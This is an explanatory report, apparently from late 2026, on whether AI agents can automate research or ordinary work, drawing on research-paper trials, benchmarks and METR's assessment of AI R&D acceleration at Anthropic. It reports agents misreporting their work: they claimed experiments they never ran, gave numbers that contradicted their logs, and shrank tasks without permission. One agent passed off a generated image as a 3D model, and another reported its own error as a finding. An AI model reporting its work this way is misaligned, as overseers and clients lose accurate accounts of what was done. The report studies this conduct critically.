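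More feedback would probably not have saved either paper, because the AI reviewers had already raised many of the faults that the experts later found. For example, one had complained that the traits were hand-picked. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. A human author would know to deal with a circular central measure before an overlong paragraph.

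### Few papers, knowing graders and a fragile scaffold

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents succeed. An agent that could answer 30% of such questions would still fail two in a row about half the time. The logs are more informative than the two grades, because similar mistakes appeared in both projects and in two earlier pilot runs.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers and might also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases can't explain much of the result, since the agents' own reviewing subagent didn't recommend acceptance in any round either. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the test and interpreted the logs.

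The scaffold is a more serious concern. The bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each time the agent lost some of its accumulated context. But the two runs failed in much the same way despite this difference. An older Claude model had also already built and released an iPhone app in a similar setup, so the scaffold could support a long engineering project.

To test the scaffold more directly, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI makes for its own models. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent found a real dataset that had changed over time or place, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.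 Kirgis and colleagues still concluded that its paper made no novel contribution. They do not report a grade from the original authors.

Stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They planned follow-up runs with Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but no results seem to have been published by early December 2026.

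There is some evidence from a related model, Claude Mythos 5. In June METR (2026) found that it could complete some software tasks that no public model had managed in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor judgments about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Opus 4.8 had made similar mistakes, so they persisted in a stronger model.

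### How 135 papers failed

Lee and colleagues tested newer models on many more questions. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. About half of the follow-ups were exploratory. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its answer becomes wrong. The agent has to work out which experiments would answer that, and it has no score to improve.

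Each of nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions that its own paper had to meet. There was no time limit. The grader then checked three things:

1. Integrity: do the paper's claims match the code and the logs?
2. Completeness: did the agent supply the paper, code and records that the task required?
3. Sufficiency: does the work meet the scientist's conditions for success?

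To pass any of these gates, a paper must meet every condition under it. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed integrity, one passed completeness, and none passed sufficiency. The text disagreed with the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the agent claimed work it had not done in 68. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

A run by Claude Fable 5 shows how an agent can lose track of what it has done. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then based its completion check on the launch program's list, not the plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept trusting this check in later reviews.

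Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when its new method performed worse than the old one on all three materials it was supposed to transfer to. In 21 runs, the agent made the task smaller without permission.

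The results differ a good deal between models.

| Model | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Papers with false claims of completed work (of 15) | Average share of the direction's conditions met | Papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for success (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 60% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 71% | 2 |
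| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 84% | 4 |

The other three agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download. None of their papers passed the integrity check, and the agents met between 44% and 53% of the conditions for their research directions.

The headline score of zero makes the best agents look worse than they are. If a task has 20 independent conditions and an agent meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Many failures also had little to do with science. In 128 papers, the required files or records were inadequate, for example because there was no plan timestamped before the experiments. A good paper by human scientists might fail for the same reason. But 83 papers missed scientific targets the scientists had set, so strict marking explains only part of the result.

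The automated grader was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models tested. It may have scored its own papers too highly, which makes its lead over Opus 5.5 in the table less certain. However, GPT-6 Astra never passed, even though this bias would have made passing easier.

The integrity results also look much worse than those of Kirgis and colleagues, who found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented results in its final papers. The grader found false claims of completed work in nine of the 15 papers by the same model. One possible reason for the difference is that the main agent in the shadow evaluations had instructions to double-check its subagents' work. The subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

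Lee and colleagues also found that an agent's longer runs did no better than its shorter ones. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after 2.9 hours, although it could have continued indefinitely. Giving agents more time is unlikely to fix the problem on its own, because an agent that treats its work as finished won't use the extra time.

### METR's judgement tasks

Kinniment and colleagues included smaller tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, and it is hard to do well. For example, an evaluation of whether a model can spot bad papers is useless if the model can get full marks by rejecting everything.

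METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR nevertheless described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Its bar is presumably lower than being useful to its staff.

In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Rating an argument is a much shorter task than writing a paper, and it needs no budget, scaffold or record of experiments, so the models' weakness here suggests that poor organisation does not explain all the failures in longer projects.

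Neither test shows how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. METR can plot the length of software tasks, but "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ratings on a scale with no units, so the distance between them can't be measured.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 similarly concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". This admission is more credible because the company has a commercial reason to present its models as capable.

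The best opposing evidence comes from TasteVal, a test of whether AI can choose useful experiments. The model proposes experiments and a separate coding agent carries them out, so the result depends mostly on which experiments the model chooses. Opus 5.5 matched the best human result across eight AI research tasks using about 43% of the experimental resources, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026). If that holds up, models may already be good at choosing the next experiment when someone else has set the goal. The TabPFN agent had the different task of deciding whether its goal still made sense.

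### Can more training close the gap?

Training seems able to fix dishonest reporting. Opus 4.8 made false claims of completed work in nine papers, and Opus 5.5, released months later, did so in two. A program can compare a paper with its logs, so developers can reward honest reports much as they reward correct code. They could similarly train agents to follow page limits and pace their spending.

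It is harder to reward an agent for knowing when to give up on an idea. To judge whether the TabPFN agent should have started again at hour 14, somebody would have to know what it would have found by doing so. AI reviewers might provide a substitute for that knowledge, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable one could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether today's reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right both times. Training agents to please the lenient reviewer that both agents in the study cited would probably make their papers worse.

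Most of these weaknesses would also matter outside research. An accountant who checked the books against an incomplete list would miss the same entries every month, and a manager who lowered the sales target for a failing product would soon be fired. Kirgis and colleagues link the agents' uncreative responses to language models' general tendency to accept the premise of a request, which also makes them fall for trick questions. If these are the last obstacles to automating research, removing them should improve agents' ordinary work at about the same time.

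Knowing what would interest other specialists is more likely to be an ability that only research needs. A capable office worker wouldn't know which evaluations METR would find useful, and doesn't need to. If models acquire this judgement last, they will reach general competence before they can automate research. The same models also struggle with philosophical arguments, which suggests a weakness broader than ignorance of a specialist field, though most jobs involve little philosophy.

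Kirgis and colleagues also caution that AI companies may need open-ended research less than these tests imply. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from new ideas and how much from raising well-defined scores, which agents already do well. AI could therefore speed up its own development considerably before it can write a good paper alone, although that would fall short of fully automating research.

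These tests are moderately strong evidence against AI automating research before it reaches general competence, because late-2026 agents fail at open-ended research for many of the same reasons that would make them unreliable employees. The results favour the two milestones arriving close together, and give weaker support to general competence arriving first. Models are improving quickly, so this evidence could soon change. If a new model passed a dozen shadow evaluations but still couldn't be trusted with routine office projects, the case for research automation coming first would be much stronger.

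## Testing models in unfamiliar settings and on everyday work

Routine projects are hard to train for because every office has its own software, habits and unwritten rules. A model that can be trusted with them has to handle situations it has never seen. In early 2026 the leading models were very bad at this. By the end of the year they had completely overcome parts of this weakness but had barely improved on others.

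### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has a few possible actions and must experiment to learn what each one does, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels build on rules from earlier ones. People designed each game by hand and left out anything that depends on cultural knowledge, so memorised facts are of little use.

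ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, counts actions as well as wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public, not chosen for puzzle skill, played the games first. The human standard for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If five players finish in 30, 35, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the standard is 40, and a model that takes 80 is half as efficient. The median excludes players who gave up, so the standard is a little tougher than the typical person's performance.

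Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%.

In one game, the player has to copy a picture by turning a container of paint and then pouring. By its fourth action, Opus had identified the button that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another button pour the paint. It never combined these findings, and it scored zero. In a different game, it won the first level in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that clicking made its character jump to a new place. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered.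 GPT-5.5 often mistook a new game for a famous one. For example, it played a puzzle about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

In September GPT-6 Astra overcame this failure, scoring as high as 99.9%. In one set of runs it beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Astra tracked each game in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. Opus had also seen the separate effects but had not combined them into rules like these.

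Astra's score depended heavily on the scaffold. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. At the highest reasoning setting, changing the scaffold alone raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. (The 99.9% came from a lower reasoning setting.) Astra scored 96.7% in the second scaffold even with reasoning set to "none", so access to its history helped more than extra reasoning.

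So people who blamed low scores on the scaffold were at least partly right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July, before Astra appeared. Tycho can have a second agent write a program that imitates the game, and it tests that program against what has happened in the game so far. But developers can study the public games in advance, so a perfect score on them means less than one on the hidden games.

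Poor visual perception is a less convincing explanation, because in the failed runs from the spring, the models usually identified what each action changed but made mistakes when generalizing those changes into a rule.

The higher score, achieved with better memory, is probably the better guide to what Astra could do at work, because customers can use the model with that memory. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard scaffold, but human players don't have to write down everything they want to remember between moves. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, since ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Players also know they are making progress each time they complete a level, while people in offices and laboratories rarely get such confirmation.

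### Longer games, and learning from them

In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. An agent has to plan far ahead and click the right things on a screen without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best models won more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with Astra winning 98%, whereas the best models six months earlier had struggled to win at all.

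At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is almost ten years old and models have learned a lot about it, so Epoch AI also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for top players. The models are clearly worse than experts, but general competence requires only the level of a capable adult, and an ordinary adult would probably lose most of these games too.

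A different weakness, in learning from experience, may matter more for work. Someone who plays a complicated board game ten times normally gets better at it. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and in July *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from it. Astra came later, and its good notes in ARC-AGI-3 suggest it might do better. But carrying a rule from one level to the next is much easier than improving at a job over several months.

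### Freelance projects, office tasks and shops

The projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected for the Remote Labor Index represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. In one, the client supplies a photograph and measurements of an engagement ring and wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of the same ring with a differently cut stone. Another client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice.

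The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score, initially 2.5%, had reached 15.8% by July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3% in November. These scores correspond to 6, 38 and about 99 acceptable results out of 240 projects.

Better scaffolds probably account for some of the rise. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run.

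Fable 5's ring was much better than any earlier model's, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a client would not have accepted it. Worse, on an architecture project, GPT-5.5 handed in an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models. The agent judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which the agents were bad at. Developers therefore don't yet have a cheap, trustworthy automatic score for training models on this work, but the best result has still risen sixteenfold in just over a year.

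Models do much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compare each model's work with a professional's. When GDPval launched in September 2025, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that the leading models were approaching experts in quality. Many GDPval tasks produce a document or a spreadsheet, whereas the Remote Labor Index has many video, sound and 3D design tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

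GDPval is no better than the Remote Labor Index as a measure of whole jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

OSWorld tests a more basic skill, operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks in the original version, while people completed about 72%. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) describes the tasks in its successor, OSWorld 2.0, as far more complicated and running across several programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the new version, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Models are mostly no longer clumsy with ordinary software, but a score in the low seventies still leaves a good deal for someone to check.

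Running a shop requires combining these skills for weeks. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, an agent orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and is scored on its net worth at the end. Models in early 2025 could make money for a while and then fail, for example after assuming that a delivery had arrived when it had not. That year, in Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to people who asked for them and lost money overall. Newer models and better tools later improved the shop's finances, but staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

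In a more recent trial, described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of its owner's time each month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of business students had come up with the plan, but stopped before launch, worried that customers would pay for a poor product. The trial therefore showed that Fable 5.2 can plan a business, but didn't test the difficult part, which is running it.

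### Work inside one organisation

Epoch AI has the best evidence on how AI models handle a particular employer's work, because it tests them on its own. It first did so in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho gave models some of his tasks and they failed all of them. One task, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The rebuilt site worked and looked good at first, but many of its forecasts differed greatly from the original's.

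The October version had 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had one attempt, its own Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Even the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced nothing that Hong and colleagues would have accepted unchanged from a person. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met that standard when Hong tested them in November.

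Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task that models had previously failed, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. On a harder design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style but still crammed so much into a graphic that it was difficult to read. Epoch AI's designer had made a clean, simple chart.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

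Epoch AI's test is harsher than a first week at work in one respect, because a new employee can ask questions and try again. It is also a strange test of everyday work, since three of its five areas are forms of research. The models did worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, and best at coding and data analysis. Their failure to meet Epoch AI's standard is therefore partly another failure at research, so it is a mistake to treat it entirely as evidence that models are better at research than at office work.

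Tax preparation has less overlap with science. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files, and requires them to find problems that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the marks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics, passed 4.8%. These pass rates exclude a lot of partly good work, although a client couldn't file a tax return in that state.

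### Why easy work can be hard for a model

Unlike a physics problem, a request from a manager usually leaves out much of the information needed to carry it out. Someone who has worked in an office for a year knows which charts the editor sent back and why, even if they have never seen any of it in writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

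More context does not always help a model that can't detect when its work is poor. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The first version, a fifteen-week website with tests, was accurate but joyless. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. Each time, the model fixed the problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not detected it on its own. Mollick admits that some of this may have happened because he did not specify the task well enough.

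People also learn while they work. An editor who tells a new designer once or twice that the charts are too crowded can expect the later ones to be simpler. A model starts its next task with the same network, plus any notes the scaffold has saved. Notes can hold a rule such as "use fewer labels", but it is harder to write down how to judge when a chart is too crowded.

Even small error rates are a problem in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. An agent that is right 99% of the time can also reach 90% if it notices and fixes nine out of every ten mistakes. This is why the pilot experiment is such a bad sign, since Astra saw the effects of its own mistake and took them for a discovery.

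But accumulating errors don't explain most failures on freelance work. They would make models fail more often on longer projects, yet the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. Errors could still be accumulating, because a project that takes a person a long time may take a model only a few steps. The simpler explanation is that a project often fails because it requires one particular skill that the model lacks.

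### Which of these failures also hold back research

| Weakness | State in late 2026 | Does research need the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the rules of a new game | Over | Yes |
| Operating ordinary software | Mostly over | Yes |
| Professional animation, sound and 3D design | Shrinking quickly | Rarely |
| Improving with experience | Little sign of it in July | Yes |
| Noticing flaws that nobody has pointed out | Persists | Yes |
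| Knowing what a client or reader wants | Persists | Partly, since researchers have to interest other specialists |

Weakness at design work is the only weakness that clearly delays general competence without also delaying research. It supports the view that AI will automate research first, but this support is shrinking month by month. Between July and November, the odds of an acceptable freelance project rose almost fourfold, from about 0.19 to 0.70, which raised the score from about 16% to 41%. Another increase of that size in the odds would take the score to about 73%.

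Most of the weaknesses that persist also hold back research, and the agents that wrote research papers had several of them. Because these weaknesses delay both automated research and general competence, they make it more likely that the two will arrive close together.

ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to the view that general competence will come before automated research. GPT-6 Astra matched people at learning its unfamiliar games, a narrow form of the adaptability that was expected to be one of the last human advantages. But none of the 15 research papers the model wrote for Lee and colleagues met the scientists' conditions.

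The professional tests also demand more than any one capable adult could be expected to do, and hardly any benchmark covers tasks most adults do without special training, such as keeping a household's affairs in order for a year. A model could therefore be closer to general competence than its failures at professional work suggest. For this reason, the results on everyday work only weakly support the view that AI will automate research before it reaches general competence. The support would be stronger if models kept failing at ordinary work after they had learned to notice their own mistakes.

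## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI is close to automating research in any field, the signs should appear first in AI research. Its experiments are programs, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as they might in biology. The researchers also work for the companies that build the models and can use the newest ones before anyone else. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all disclosed information about whether using AI has sped up their progress, and their answers differ.

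### Why faster coding need not double progress

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of it. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), whose earlier paper introduced METR's task horizons, used the same figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the argument.

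A small calculation shows why the gain in code can be so much larger than the gain in research. Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and the rest no faster. Of every 100 hours, the first 60 shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay as they were. The work now takes 46 hours, so the whole runs about 2.2 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, then

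overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Even if AI did its 60% of the work instantly, the whole project would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before. If coding were 40% of the work instead, making it ten times faster would make the whole project about 1.6 times as fast.

The formula covers only the researcher's own work. Better models also depend on experiments, which need computing power that faster programming does not provide. AI progress could therefore be less than twice as fast even when researchers work 2.2 times as fast.

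The formula can also understate the gain, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. An Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of programming, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Some of those extra experiments will pay off, although researchers presumably ran the most promising experiments before AI made the others quicker to program.

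### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR came unusually close to measuring the speedup directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models), and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa, it did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

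The public part of the assessment is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had been rising by 12 points a year and then rose by 23 points a year, the ratio of the two rates would be about 1.9. Models that Anthropic never released are dated by the day most employees could use them.

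In METR's main analysis the ratio was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Lewis's objection to capability indices, because a ratio of growth rates means little unless a point represents the same progress everywhere on the scale.

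The ratio also depends on the choice of models, falling to 1.4 when METR includes those from other developers. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later growth look larger by comparison, and some of that growth may have been catching up.

The unreleased models are evidence in the other direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were available. Those later models stayed on the faster trend, which makes it less likely that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

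Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the team limited this conclusion to "well specified tasks". The index provides little evidence about whether models are improving as quickly at deciding when an idea has failed.

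### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one researcher METR interviewed called it probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

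On the simplest reading, a ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic's pace had risen by 90%. AI would account for 72 of those 90 percentage points, and without it the company would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. With the ratio of 1.4, AI would have added only about 32 percentage points.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they include METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz writes that they include the analysis of what might slow progress. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than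 would be ideal".

There are still some reasons to trust that judgement. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's public account has been a little more cautious than its private one. According to Brinsa, its public report in August described the gain from AI as significant but short of a doubling. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

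### What AI would have to do to double the pace

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

First, a model's capability depends on both the algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra settles on two to three times as fast.

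*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the lower end of that range. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. If algorithms had contributed 80% of the growth, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of growth.

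In the second step, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, finding algorithms twice as fast would then take 4 times the labour, and three times as fast would take 9 times.

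Putting this together with the earlier formula shows how much of the researchers' work AI would have to speed up:

| Share of the work made ten times faster | Speed-up of the researchers' work | Speed-up in finding algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 83% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 3.0 |

If AI speeds up only the coding, a company would probably fall in one of the first two rows. The other two require AI to speed up nearly everything a researcher does, including reading results and deciding what to try next.

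Third, easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI would now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The answer also depends on how well extra labour can replace scarce chips. Cotra's square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which finding algorithms twice as fast would take 4 times the labour. At 0.7, the value Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, it would take about 5.4 times the labour.

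Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people voted by adding emoji to a message. For staff to be 12 times faster overall, at most a twelfth of their work, about 8%, could still take as long as before. They may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they hand to Claude.

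METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and similar surveys had produced poorly calibrated answers. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Experiments are a better check than surveys, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) recalls that METR's trial with tools from early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers 20% slower. A follow-up with newer tools gave unreliable results because many programmers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. These programmers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out would hide some of the speed-up.

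Cotra's model and METR's estimate are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly writes code. Either AI already helps with almost all of a researcher's job, or progress has sped up by less than a factor of two, or AI accounts for less of the speedup than METR estimates. A ratio of 1.4 would remove most of the conflict, because more modest help from AI could explain it.

### OpenAI's research intern

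OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents do day to day. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

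The same post reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they discover. One agent running around the clock would count as three workdays, even if it spent the night on an idea that didn't work.

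Success rates are more useful. On 18 November, OpenAI published its second post titled *Research acceleration*, this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It reports that when researchers delegated tasks of two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them without intervention, up from 23% in March.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher needs half an hour to explain a three-hour task and check the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves an average of about 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. The researcher can save more by delegating several tasks at once or by reusing parts of a failed attempt.

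But the two rates may not refer to equally difficult tasks, because researchers decide what to delegate. OpenAI says researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is. They may also have learned which jobs agents handle well, which would make it look larger.

The 46% average hides big differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training. Both kinds of task are engineering, so the difference isn't simply between coding and judgement. A researcher who relied on the average would trust agents too much with inference software and too little with training runs.

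Some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent time in a day, so they apparently still find the agents worth a lot of money. But OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because AI research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

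### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

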